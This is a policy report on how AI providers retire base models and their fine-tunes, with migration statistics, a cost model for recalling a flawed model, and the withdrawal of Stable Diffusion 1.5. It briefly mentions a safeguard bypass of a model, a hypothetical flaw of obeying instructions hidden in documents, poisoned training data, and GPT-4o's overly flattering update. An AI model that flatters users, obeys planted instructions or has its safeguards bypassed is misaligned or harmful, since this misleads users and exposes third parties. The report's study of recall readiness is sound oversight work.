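On 6 July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would retire ada, babbage, curie and davinci, the four GPT-3 models that customers could fine-tune. It had not yet opened fine-tuning on any newer model, so the retirement affected practically every fine-tune its customers had. These fine-tunes were a small part of the business by then, since a newer interface for chat models accounted for 97% of GPT use through the company's API.

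Customers who used the plain models did not need to do anything. From 4 January 2024, requests for davinci would go to its replacement, davinci-002. Owners of fine-tunes, however, had to train a new model.

When the notice came out, customers with fine-tuned models had no new base model on which to train a replacement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, the company released davinci-002 and a smaller model, babbage-002, on 22 August and opened fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 Turbo the same day. That left customers 135 of the original 182 days to train a replacement, test it and switch over.

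OpenAI also said in the August announcement that on 4 January 2024 it would turn off the old fine-tuning endpoint, the address to which customers' programs sent their training jobs, along with every model made through it. A davinci fine-tune would therefore have stopped working that day even if OpenAI had kept davinci. OpenAI chose which fine-tunes to withdraw by the tool that made them. It could presumably choose by training date as well, if it wanted to withdraw only those affected by a fault in the training process.

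Customers got fairly little in exchange. OpenAI promised people who had fine-tuned the older models priority access to fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and support with the move, which it acknowledged was "challenging". It did not offer to pay for retraining, though it agreed to cover the cost of reprocessing texts for users of its old embedding models (which turn texts into lists of numbers that a computer can compare).

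The training fee was small. In OpenAI's example, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on a 100,000-token file for three passes cost $2.40, and the price per token was about a quarter of davinci's training price. For most owners, checking the new model would have cost more than training it.

The shutdown seems to have gone ahead as planned. OpenAI lists it under past deprecations, and a developer who keeps a list of model dates in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* describes the family as "all dead". Microsoft kept ada, babbage, curie and davinci on Azure until 14 June 2024. Its policy at the time was to retire a fine-tune on the same date as its base, so anyone with a davinci fine-tune on Azure could have kept using it for five months after OpenAI's customers lost theirs.

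### Fine-tunes that outlived their base

On 6 November 2023, two months before the GPT-3 shutdown, OpenAI announced that on 13 September 2024 it would shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a variant that accepted longer inputs. Unlike with GPT-3, it said that existing fine-tunes of the two models were "not affected" and that customers would only lose the ability to make new ones.

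OpenAI set no end date for those fine-tunes until April 2026, when it chose 23 October 2026, just over two years after it shut down the base. It listed them as fine-tunes of GPT-3.5 Turbo, without version numbers, and in the forum list the developer took this to include fine-tunes of the June 2023 version.

OpenAI did not say why it exempted the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 Turbo had been available for less than three months when OpenAI issued the notice. Retiring those models with their base would have affected some of the customers OpenAI had just asked to leave GPT-3.

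For two years, then, requests to gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 failed while requests to its fine-tunes succeeded. OpenAI must have kept either the base or complete copies of the fine-tunes on its servers. This matters for recall, because a model can disappear from a provider's public list and still be in use in customers' products. If a researcher had discovered a serious flaw in gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 in 2025, anyone who checked the list might have concluded that the model was no longer in use. Outsiders also couldn't have tested the base to find out whether the flaw came from it.

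A provider can also stop new fine-tuning without shutting anything down. On 29 August 2024 OpenAI told customers that from 28 October they could no longer train models on babbage-002 and davinci-002. The two bases and their existing fine-tunes stayed available. OpenAI did not announce a shutdown of the bases until September 2025, when it set the date for 28 September 2026. It later said their fine-tunes would end on 23 October 2026, 25 days after the bases. Fine-tunes of the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same 25 days between their base's shutdown and their own.

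A customer who followed OpenAI's advice could lose several models in a row. Suppose the company that lost its davinci fine-tune in January 2024 had trained a replacement on davinci-002, as OpenAI recommended. From October 2024 the company could no longer retrain the replacement when its products changed, and it was due to lose that model in October 2026. OpenAI then suggested GPT-5.4 mini as a substitute, but customers apparently could not fine-tune it. OpenAI's July 2026 list shows fine-tuning as available for only four of the models that would remain after the shutdowns announced by then: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. If the company trained its third model on one of those, OpenAI would shut it down on 14 January 2027, 83 days after the second.

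### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

The April 2026 notice set 23 October as the end date for fine-tunes of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, babbage-002, davinci-002 and o4-mini, a small model built for step-by-step reasoning. On the forum, one customer urged OpenAI to keep the fine-tunes above all, because people had spent so much time adjusting them. Another said they would rather move to Mistral or another open model than fine-tune with OpenAI again.

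Two weeks later OpenAI began to close the fine-tuning service itself. From 7 May it accepted no training jobs from organisations that had never run one. From 2 July it also turned away organisations that had not used a fine-tune in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting jobs from everyone else. In an email that a customer quoted in the thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, OpenAI promised that existing fine-tunes would keep working until it retired their base model.

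At that point the promise looked open-ended for anyone using GPT-4.1, because OpenAI had not announced the model's retirement. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer worried that the money spent on a GPT-4.1 mini fine-tune would be wasted. Another expected six months' warning of a shutdown. On 14 October OpenAI gave three months' notice that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on 14 January 2027. Its current rule ties fine-tunes to their base model, so fine-tunes of these four will shut down the same day. A customer who trains a model just before the fine-tuning service closes on 6 January will be able to use it for about a week.

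No base with self-serve fine-tunes appears to remain available after 14 January. The four models in that notice are the four that the developer's list marked in July, and OpenAI had already scheduled the other bases on the list that had fine-tunes. The list is unofficial, but if it is wrong, it most likely includes too many bases, because a forum member reported in May that ordinary training jobs were possible only on the GPT-4.1 models.

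Some fine-tunes may continue privately on dedicated capacity that OpenAI may sell after a shutdown. The term "self-serve" does not rule out fine-tuning by special arrangement.

It is harder to confirm that the October shutdown happened on time. By 18 November OpenAI had removed every model due to shut down on 23 October from its list of upcoming shutdowns, along with those due on 28 September. This is consistent with the models having stopped, but it is indirect evidence, and the list has contained mistakes. For example, it gave both 26 March and 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4. A forum member reported that this model had already stopped working when OpenAI announced the later date.

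### Microsoft's separate timetable

In March 2025 Microsoft still gave fine-tunes the same end date as their base. Two months later a Microsoft employee's post, *What's new in Azure AI Foundry Fine Tuning* (2025), announced that customers could keep using fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini models for 12 months after the bases retired. The extension was automatic and free, and customers could deploy their models in additional regions during the extra year. Microsoft wanted to help customers who did not have time to retrain and test a replacement before the base retired.

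By July 2025, Microsoft had made the extension a general rule for fine-tunes of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and later models. Under the rule, new training ends when the base retires, but customers can use their existing fine-tunes for another year. The rule left out GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose fine-tunes on Azure still retired with their base. Meanwhile, OpenAI was keeping fine-tunes of that model's June 2023 version available without the base.

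Microsoft will now support fine-tunes of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for longer than OpenAI will, which reverses the earlier pattern. OpenAI will end the fine-tunes with their bases in January 2027. Under Microsoft's June 2026 schedule, the bases retire from Azure in October 2026 and the fine-tunes in October 2027. Existing fine-tuning customers can train new models until at least April 2027, six months after the bases retire. These dates are provisional. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) gave 31 September, an invalid date, as the earliest end of training and 31 March 2027 as the end of GPT-4o fine-tunes.

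Microsoft has a commercial reason to be generous. In the February post, it mentions hundreds of customers who had put trillions of tokens through fine-tunes of the two GPT-4o models, and it invites new customers to bring their training data to Azure and fine-tune there. This offer will have expired for most customers who are about to lose a fine-tune at OpenAI. Under the June schedule, Microsoft was to close GPT-4.1 training to new customers on 14 October 2026, the same day OpenAI had announced for the end of its GPT-4.1 fine-tunes.

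The next table compares the two companies. The Azure dates in the first three rows follow from Microsoft's rule at the time, which was to retire a fine-tune together with its base model.

| Base model | OpenAI ends the base | OpenAI ends its fine-tunes | Azure ends its fine-tunes | Did OpenAI's shutdown happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada, babbage, curie, davinci | 4 January 2024 | 4 January 2024 | 14 June 2024 | Yes, according to OpenAI's list of past deprecations |
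| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | 13 September 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 13 February 2025 | Base: yes. Fine-tunes: probably |
| babbage-002, davinci-002 | 28 September 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 27 January 2025 | Probably |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 | Probably |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 16 October 2027 | Probably |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 | Not yet due |
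| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 | Not yet due |

Which company keeps fine-tunes available longer varies by model. Azure's customers lost davinci-002 almost 21 months before OpenAI's fine-tunes of it were due to end, but they should keep GPT-4o fine-tunes more than eight months longer than OpenAI's customers.

A retirement on Azure can also be harder to date than it appears in the table, because Microsoft has retired models region by region, and a base may be gone in one region but still running in another. According to Microsoft, every request to a retired base returns the error "410 Gone". A fine-tune within its extra year still works.

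The difference would matter if someone discovered a dangerous flaw in GPT-4o in the spring of 2027. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had shut down the model and its customers' fine-tunes months earlier, but fine-tunes of the same model would still be running at Microsoft.

### Google and Amazon

Google has discontinued tuned models together with their bases. Google Cloud told customers that it would discontinue Gemini 1.5 Pro-002, Gemini 1.5 Flash-002 and their fine-tuned versions on 24 September 2025. It later recorded both base models as retired on that date, and it defines "retired" as permanently deactivated.

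Those models ran on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* (2025), the deprecation of Gemini 1.5 Flash-001 in May 2025 left the Gemini API, a simpler service, with no model that customers could tune, though the company planned to bring the feature back.

One customer had trained a model on that base in April, only weeks before, and could no longer use it. The customer's forum post, *Gemini-1.5-flash-001-tuning is not found for API version v1beta*, reproduces an error showing that the service could not find the base. The service still returned a record of the tuned model, including its creation date, but the field for supported actions was empty.

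Google's customers have had trouble finding out in advance what will happen to their tuned models. In *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, Cristobal noticed that Vertex AI listed 5 February 2026 as the expiry date for both a tuned model and its base, and asked whether the tuned model would really stop working. Cristobal was told that it remained supported "at this time" and that policies could change. By March 2026 Google had moved the base's retirement to 1 June. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, another customer, who runs a live service on tuned versions of that model, asked a similar question about a shutdown due on 17 October 2026. The evidence suggests that tuned models end with their base, but these customers did not find a clear statement of this.

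Amazon Web Services (AWS) let customers fine-tune Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on its Bedrock service. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives the base model's retirement schedule. On 10 March 2026 the model entered a notice period that AWS calls Legacy. AWS warned users to expect higher prices, set by Anthropic, from 10 June. On 10 September AWS removed the model from most of its American and European regions. It removed the model from a few other regions in November, ending with Canada on 27 November.

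During the notice period, owners could keep using their fine-tunes and set up new pay-per-use deployments, but they could not train new fine-tunes. AWS gives customised models no separate end date and urges owners to finish migrating before the base model's end date. Claude 3 Haiku fine-tunes therefore probably stopped working when their base was retired, although AWS does not say so outright. AWS also allows exceptions for customers who have a private agreement with the developer for continued access.

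The same rules applied when AWS removed Meta's Llama 3.2 models on 7 July 2026, although owners of Llama fine-tunes could train replacements on the same base elsewhere.

AWS's new rules for models launched since 7 September 2026 include a provision that would help with a recall. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock follows OpenAI's own end-of-life terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance. If OpenAI withdrew the model, AWS would be expected to withdraw it on the same terms. Microsoft's timetable for GPT-4o fine-tunes is not tied to OpenAI's in this way.

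### Why the providers ended these models

As with GPT-3, no company attributes the later retirements to a flaw in the model. When OpenAI announced the end of babbage-002 and davinci-002 in September 2025, it cited declining use, reliability and a simpler choice of models. It repeated the last two reasons in April 2026. One customer on the forum replied that these reasons did not justify ending models that people had relied on for years.

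The timing also suggests that the retirement was routine. Google typically announces a model's retirement date at release, and a date chosen then cannot be a response to a fault found later. Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro-002 on 24 September 2024 and retired it exactly one year later.

Providers also readily postpone retirements. In April 2024, Microsoft gave 1 August as the earliest date for retiring the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It then moved the date to October, November, January and finally 13 February 2025. Microsoft probably would not have kept the model available for six more months if it had thought the model dangerous.

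Safety may still have had some influence. OpenAI introduces its list by saying that it retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, but this is a general reason, and OpenAI does not identify a defect in any of the bases whose fine-tunes it ended. Providers may also have disabled individual harmful fine-tunes. A company that caught one customer's model helping with fraud could switch off that model alone and would have no reason to list it publicly as a retirement.

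The later retirements, like GPT-3's, show that a provider can end every fine-tune of a base on a date it chooses. But if the provider retires a flawed base in the ordinary way, the fine-tunes could keep running for a year or more. To recall the model, the provider would have to order both the base and its fine-tunes shut down, including the fine-tunes at its partners.

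## Whether a provider could withdraw flawed fine-tunes quickly, and what it would cost

OpenAI's policy already allows it to order such a shutdown without the usual notice. But a provider may not use this power in time, because cutting off a flawed model also breaks the products built on it, and the provider may have to decide before it knows how serious the flaw is.

### What notice customers can expect

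OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for a specialised variant, such as one built for programming. Preview models may get as little as two weeks.

In June 2026 OpenAI still promised customers "as much notice as reasonably possible" if it used its exception for safety or compliance, but by November it had dropped that promise. It can therefore shut a model down without notice and not break its published rules. However, the policy does not require it to act quickly, because it neither defines a safety concern nor sets a deadline for acting on one.

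The dedicated capacity that OpenAI may sell after a shutdown would make a recall harder. OpenAI would have to refuse new requests for this capacity and stop any private copies it was already running, and the policy has no rule for doing either.

OpenAI does not always keep to its minimum notice periods. The four GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models due to shut down in January are generally available, yet their users got only three months' notice. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 users the full six months. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that the announcement gives no reason for the difference. OpenAI's *Changelog*, which recorded the deprecation of four speech-to-text models in August, has no October entry for the four GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

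It seems unlikely that OpenAI used the safety exception without saying so, since a company worried about a dangerous flaw would hardly leave the models on sale for another three months. A shortage of computing capacity is a more plausible reason. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), OpenAI generally retires models from ChatGPT when they are two generations old, to free capacity for newer ones. It has not said that the same reasoning applies to its API.

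Customers cannot tell from a short notice whether a model is being recalled for a flaw or retired for commercial reasons. A hospital told that its model will shut down in three months might want to recheck old patient summaries if the model is flawed, but has no need to if the provider is freeing up capacity.

### How quickly a provider can switch a model off

Anthropic had to withdraw two new models quickly in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. According to the newsletter AI Central's *Grounded*, by 9:59 that evening requests to either model returned an error that directed users to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The newsletter's times may be unreliable,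 because it puts the order on a Thursday and 12 June was a Friday. If they are right, the shutdown took less than five hours.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider recalling fine-tunes could face a similar problem. If a fault affected only the fine-tunes trained in one month, the provider would need records of when it trained each one to spare the rest.

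Anthropic also doubted that the danger justified the order. It understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the bypass was used to find a few minor, already known security holes, which other public models could find without a bypass. Customers still went without both models until 1 July, 19 days after the order.

This was an easier case than a recall of fine-tunes would be. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and they could switch to Opus 4.8 at once. A provider recalling fine-tunes would have to find every model derived from the flawed base, including those that customers had trained in several rounds, and would have no ready-made replacements to offer. It could send requests to a newer model, but that model would lack the customer's training. A law firm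 might get fluent contract summaries in the wrong format, with nothing to warn its staff that the model had changed.

### What customers do when they lose a model

The best evidence of how customers cope with a model's retirement comes from public code. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for commits (saved changes to a program) that moved an application off a retiring model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The search found 22,555 commits from 2024 to 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement notice and studied timing in the 3,933 of those whose model had already shut down.

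Two researchers read a sample of 300 matched commits and agreed that 62% actually migrated away from a retired model. Many of the others only updated a list of models or mentioned the model's name. These false matches were more common before shutdown, so correcting for them raised the share of migrations that came after shutdown from 72% to 82% (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%).

A late migration does not always mean a product broke. The two readers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a live product and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage. Most of the rest were edits that tidied up lists of models. On those figures, about a third of all migrations were emergency repairs made after the model was no longer available.

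Developers who made the change late were often months late. Only 9% of the late changes came within a week of shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. Some developers may not have known that anything was wrong, because their programs hid the error. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Hospital software that hid a missing model in a similar way might file a blank or standard summary, which could be more dangerous than an obvious failure.

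Kim found that late migrations were less common when providers gave longer notice. In four Anthropic retirements with 60 to 62 days' notice, between 79% and 97% of migrations were late. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, an interface for building chat assistants, about one in seven were late. In Kim's statistical model, notice 2.7 times as long cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters.

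That estimate probably makes six months' notice look more useful than it is. Before any correction for false matches, 81% of migrations in Kim's data were late across the four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice, compared with 85% across the four Anthropic retirements with about 60 days' notice. Only the retirement with one year's notice had a much lower share of late migrations, and it involved an interface that developers had to rewrite their code to stop using, which may have made them plan ahead. Differences between the two companies' customers could also explain part of the pattern, because all the notices of under four months in the comparison were Anthropic's and all the longer ones were OpenAI's.

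Fine-tuned applications needed by far the largest code changes, with a median of 693 lines across 14 files. Half of the applications that relied only on written instructions to the model needed six or fewer added lines. However, Kim counted only 62 fine-tuned applications and identified them from the content of the code changes. In the smaller set that the two readers had confirmed as genuine, the medians for fine-tuned applications and two other complex kinds ranged from 224 to 411 lines. Fine-tuning clearly makes a move harder, but 693 is a rough figure. It also excludes doctors' checks of the new model's summaries, the work that would take a hospital longest.

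Kim's method covers only changes to public code, and only those whose description names the retired model. It omits projects that their owners abandoned after the shutdown, so the true record may be worse. But a business with a support contract and staff on call may respond faster than a volunteer with a hobby project. Popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones, which gives some reason to doubt that professionals do much better, though popularity on GitHub is a poor measure of how well a company runs its systems.

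Only 8% of the migrations that named a new model went to a different company, so a provider that shuts down a model may lose fewer customers than it expects. This is less reassuring for fine-tunes at OpenAI, because a customer who still wants one after January will probably have to leave.

### A flaw found on day 0

Suppose a provider discovers a serious flaw in a base model whose fine-tunes run 1,000 customers' applications. The provider can shut everything down immediately, or give 60 days' or six months' notice.

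Kim's figures allow a rough comparison if we assume that 15% of customers move within a 60-day notice period and 19% within six months, at an even rate in each case, and that the rest recover at the pace Kim observed for late migrations. With no notice, all customers count as late. An application-day is one application running, or failing to run, for one day.

| Shutdown | Application-days of use with the flaw | Applications without a replacement at shutdown | Still without one a month later | Application-days without a model in the three months after shutdown |
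|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | 1,000 | 730 | 61,000 |
| After 60 days | 55,500 | 850 | 620 | 52,000 |
| After six months | 163,000 | 810 | 590 | 49,000 |

Compared with an immediate shutdown, 60 days' notice saves about 9,100 application-days of broken service and adds 55,500 application-days of exposure to the flaw. Let h be the average harm that the flaw does in a day of use, including harm to outsiders, and c the cost of a day without the model. An immediate shutdown is better if

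55,500h > 9,100c

or, roughly, if a day without the model costs less than six times as much as a day with the flaw. Extending the notice from 60 days to six months is harder to justify. It saves only about 2,400 more application-days of broken service for another 107,000 of exposure, so c would have to be about 44 times h.

If the hospital's model occasionally gets a date wrong and doctors catch most of the mistakes, losing it could easily cost the hospital more than six times as much per day as keeping it. In that case, the provider should give notice and tell customers what to check. If the model lets an outsider extract patients' records, h is far higher and the provider should shut it down that day.

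The threshold of six is approximate. The table treats every late application as out of service. If only 40% were, an estimate based on the share of repairs among Kim's late migrations, the threshold would rise to about 15. But fine-tunes take longer to replace than most applications, which would lower the threshold. If none of the late customers had a replacement within three months, it would fall to about four.

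The harm may also grow during the notice period. Customers are more likely to hurry if the provider explains the flaw, but attackers can use the same explanation to exploit it. If a provider announced that its models obeyed instructions hidden in documents and then left them running for 60 days, attackers could exploit the flaw throughout that time.

Filtering some of the model's outputs would reduce h while customers looked for a replacement, but a filter can't help much if the provider does not yet understand the flaw.

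Reaching customers is a separate problem. Kim found several developers who learned of a retirement only when their requests failed, and notes that emailing the account that set up the connection is useless if it belonged to a contractor who has left. Kim suggests adding a warning to the model's responses, where the customer's software can detect it. In an emergency, the warning would reach even a company whose contact details were years out of date.

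### Pressure to keep a flawed model

Users may object to a withdrawal even when the provider has a good reason for it. OpenAI once quickly corrected GPT-4o in ChatGPT, its consumer product, and once reversed its withdrawal of the model after users objected.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. It could do this without interrupting the service because it had the previous version ready. But a customer who has fine-tuned a flawed version has to train again, even if the provider restores the earlier base.

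In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). After users protested, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to move work such as creative ideation and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. According to Nairametrics (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised ample notice before any future retirement.

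On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that by then only 0.1% of users chose the model on any given day. Users complained again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI says business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions) until 3 April, and the model remained available through the API.

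The protests therefore delayed the removal by about six months. OpenAI had no urgent safety reason to insist on it in August 2025, so its retreat is weak evidence of what it would do about a dangerous model. It is more worrying that the users most affected by a flaw may be the ones who most want to keep it. The Decoder describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style, and some users had become attached to the model. The update that OpenAI withdrew in April had an extreme form of the same trait.

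A similar protest followed in November 2026, when OpenAI announced it would remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発* reports that some users asked OpenAI to keep the old model available with usage limits or for an extra charge. That would be a sensible compromise for a sound model, but after a recall it would let paying users keep using the flawed one.

Owners of fine-tunes have less public influence than ChatGPT's users, because there are fewer of them and each uses a different model. They may have more influence in private, because a hospital group or a bank can call the provider's sales team and threaten to cancel a contract without outsiders hearing about it.

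### What a shutdown cannot reach

Even after a prompt and complete shutdown, customers still have their training data. The data is harmless if the flaw came from the base model, and customers can use it to build a replacement. If the flaw came from the data, for example because someone had slipped malicious examples into it, customers can train the same flaw into their next model at another company. The provider can warn them but cannot delete their files.

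A fine-tune's outputs also remain after the provider withdraws it. Suppose the law firm used its model to summarise 50,000 contracts. The summaries stay in the firm's records, mistakes included, and someone has to decide which ones to check again. If a software supplier had used those summaries to train a small model, that model would keep running on the supplier's machines. The provider could not shut it down and might not know that it existed.

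Distillation is training one model on another's outputs, and developers already try to prevent it for commercial and safety reasons. AI Central reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5, the service passed requests that looked like distillation to the less capable Opus 4.8. Such controls act on requests as they arrive, so they cannot recover outputs a customer has already saved. They may also miss a customer who collects training examples slowly through ordinary use.

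Whether a distilled model has the original's flaw depends on the outputs it was trained on. A model trained only on correct contract summaries might be sound. But the provider could not test it without the owner's cooperation, which puts the provider in the same position as a developer whose open-weight model has been downloaded.

### How to test a provider's ability to recall

A provider could test how well a recall would work by holding a drill. The easiest time would be shortly before a planned retirement, when customers should already be preparing to leave. For instance, OpenAI could switch off every fine-tune of GPT-4.1 for an hour in the week before the January shutdown, after telling customers the day but not the time.

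The drill should start with staff listing every fine-tune of the base model, including those produced by later rounds of training, copies on dedicated capacity and copies hosted by partners such as Microsoft, and recording how long this took. They could then measure how long it took for the last one to stop serving requests, and what share of customers noticed and responded. An outside auditor could hold a few test fine-tunes, without telling staff which ones they were, and check that all of them stopped.

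An hour's interruption would disrupt customers' work, and some customers would need an exemption. The hospital, for example, should not lose its summaries in the middle of a shift. The exemptions would also show which customers the provider would hesitate to cut off in a real emergency.

A drill cannot show how long a provider would take to decide to withdraw flawed fine-tunes, because managers in a scheduled exercise do not have to weigh an uncertain danger against angry customers and lost revenue. Only a real emergency can show that, and only if the provider publishes when it first learned of the flaw, when it decided to act and when the last flawed fine-tune stopped running.

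## What has happened when an open-weight base was withdrawn

The developer of an open-weight model can delete its own copy from a model hub, but not the copies others have downloaded. Runway and Microsoft have deleted models that people were misusing, and the hub Civitai has deleted tens of thousands of fine-tunes. In each case, copies were soon available elsewhere. It is much less clear whether fewer people used the models afterwards.

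### Abuse images in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes pictures from written descriptions. The New York company Runway released it in October 2022, building on work by a research group in Munich and using computing power from Stability AI. The training pictures came from LAION-5B, an index of billions of web images compiled by the nonprofit LAION.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the index for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images and used image classifiers to look for others. He found many hundreds of known images, and outside parties confirmed many more. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) put the total at over 1,000.

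Thiel recommended that certain models be "deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". One press account applied this to every model trained on LAION-5B, another only to models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked proper safeguards. On either reading, he was asking distributors to stop handing out copies, not to recall existing ones.

LAION took down its index immediately. Eight months later it released a cleaned version, with more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images removed. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) describes how, before that release, the child-safety nonprofit found what appeared to be a copy of the old index on Hugging Face. Thorn reported it, and Hugging Face disabled access.

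### Runway deletes its copy

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, 253 days after Thiel's report. The only reason it gave, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, was a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company days earlier why the model was still public, but the timing alone does not show that his question prompted the removal.

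Runway therefore presented the deletion as a retirement, explaining that the model was old without mentioning the abuse images.

A representative of Hugging Face told Harris and his co-author that the hub itself had not removed the model. It could have done so. In an earlier dispute, Stability AI had asked Hugging Face to take down the same repository (the folder that holds a model's files on the hub) as a leak of its intellectual property. In *Report : Legal issue(s)*, julien-c, writing for Hugging Face, reserved the right to disable the repository, and Stability AI later dropped the request. Thorn found no sign that GitHub or Civitai, which also hosted the model, or the people who had uploaded it there had removed it.

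New copies appeared on Hugging Face as well. Comfy-Org describes its copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, as the "exact original hash-identical model". If that is right, it can produce whatever Runway's could. Comfy-Org says it keeps the model for technical reasons and accessibility, for example so that people can test older models. ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is a copy of Comfy-Org's upload, and flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* offers another mirror, with a notice that it has no connection with Runway. These two mirrors were online in the summer of 2026.

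Companies also kept working with the model. DeepInfra, which rents out models, still listed it in September 2025, with a setting for the strength of any adapter the customer added. OpenVINO, a project that adapts models to run efficiently on ordinary hardware, published a converted version, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov*. Judging by its dates, OpenVINO uploaded the files about three to six months after Runway's deletion, so people were still making new derivatives of the model.

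The re-uploads also drew many downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and ranked the models added in the final year. DeepSeek-R1, a widely publicised Chinese text model, came first with 2.8% of downloads. "stable-diffusion-v1-5" came second with 2.4%, and "stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive" came fifth with 1.1%. Neither can be Runway's original, which dated from 2022, and the second name matches Comfy-Org's repository. Together the two re-uploads accounted for 3.5% of downloads, more than DeepSeek-R1.

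This is strong evidence that the model was still easy to get, but weaker evidence about how far a hub could limit access if it tried, because Hugging Face left the copies up. Nobody has yet tested what happens when a developer and the main hubs remove a base model together and keep removing the mirrors.

### What stopped working

The deletion did cause trouble, mostly for software that still pointed to the old address of Runway's repository. Dhruv Nair, who works on Hugging Face's Diffusers library for running image generators, explained one such fault to users.

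People often share a full fine-tune of Stable Diffusion as a single file containing all its weights. To load such a file, the Diffusers library also needs a description of how the parts of the model fit together, which it looked up in Runway's repository. After Runway withdrew the repository, these fine-tunes loaded only if the user's computer had saved a copy of it during an earlier session, even though all the weights were already on the user's disk.

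The workaround was to give Diffusers the address of another repository with the same layout. Nair suggested DreamShaper, a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5, as a stand-in for the deleted base. He also promised a permanent fix as soon as possible.

An adapter's owner needed the base's weights as well as the description. ByteDance, for instance, publishes adapters that work with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and its sample code used the old address. A month after the deletion, CaioXapelaum (2024) proposed a two-line correction in *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated*. The copies had the same weights as the original, so an adapter would work with them as before.

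| What the user had | After the deletion | What restored it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 in local storage | Still ran | Nothing needed |
| A full fine-tune saved with its own description | Still ran | Nothing needed |
| A full fine-tune in a single file, with Runway's repository in local storage | Still loaded | Nothing needed |
| A full fine-tune in a single file, without Runway's repository | Diffusers could not find the description | The address of a similar repository |
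| An adapter, with the base in local storage | Still ran | Nothing needed |
| An adapter without the base | Could not run | A complete copy of the base from another address |

Withdrawing a base model could disable adapters more easily than any other kind of fine-tune. If every hub removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its copies, people who had kept only an adapter would eventually be unable to use it, while people with full fine-tunes could keep using theirs. But anyone who trains an adapter on their own computer must have had the base there at some point, and many will have kept it.

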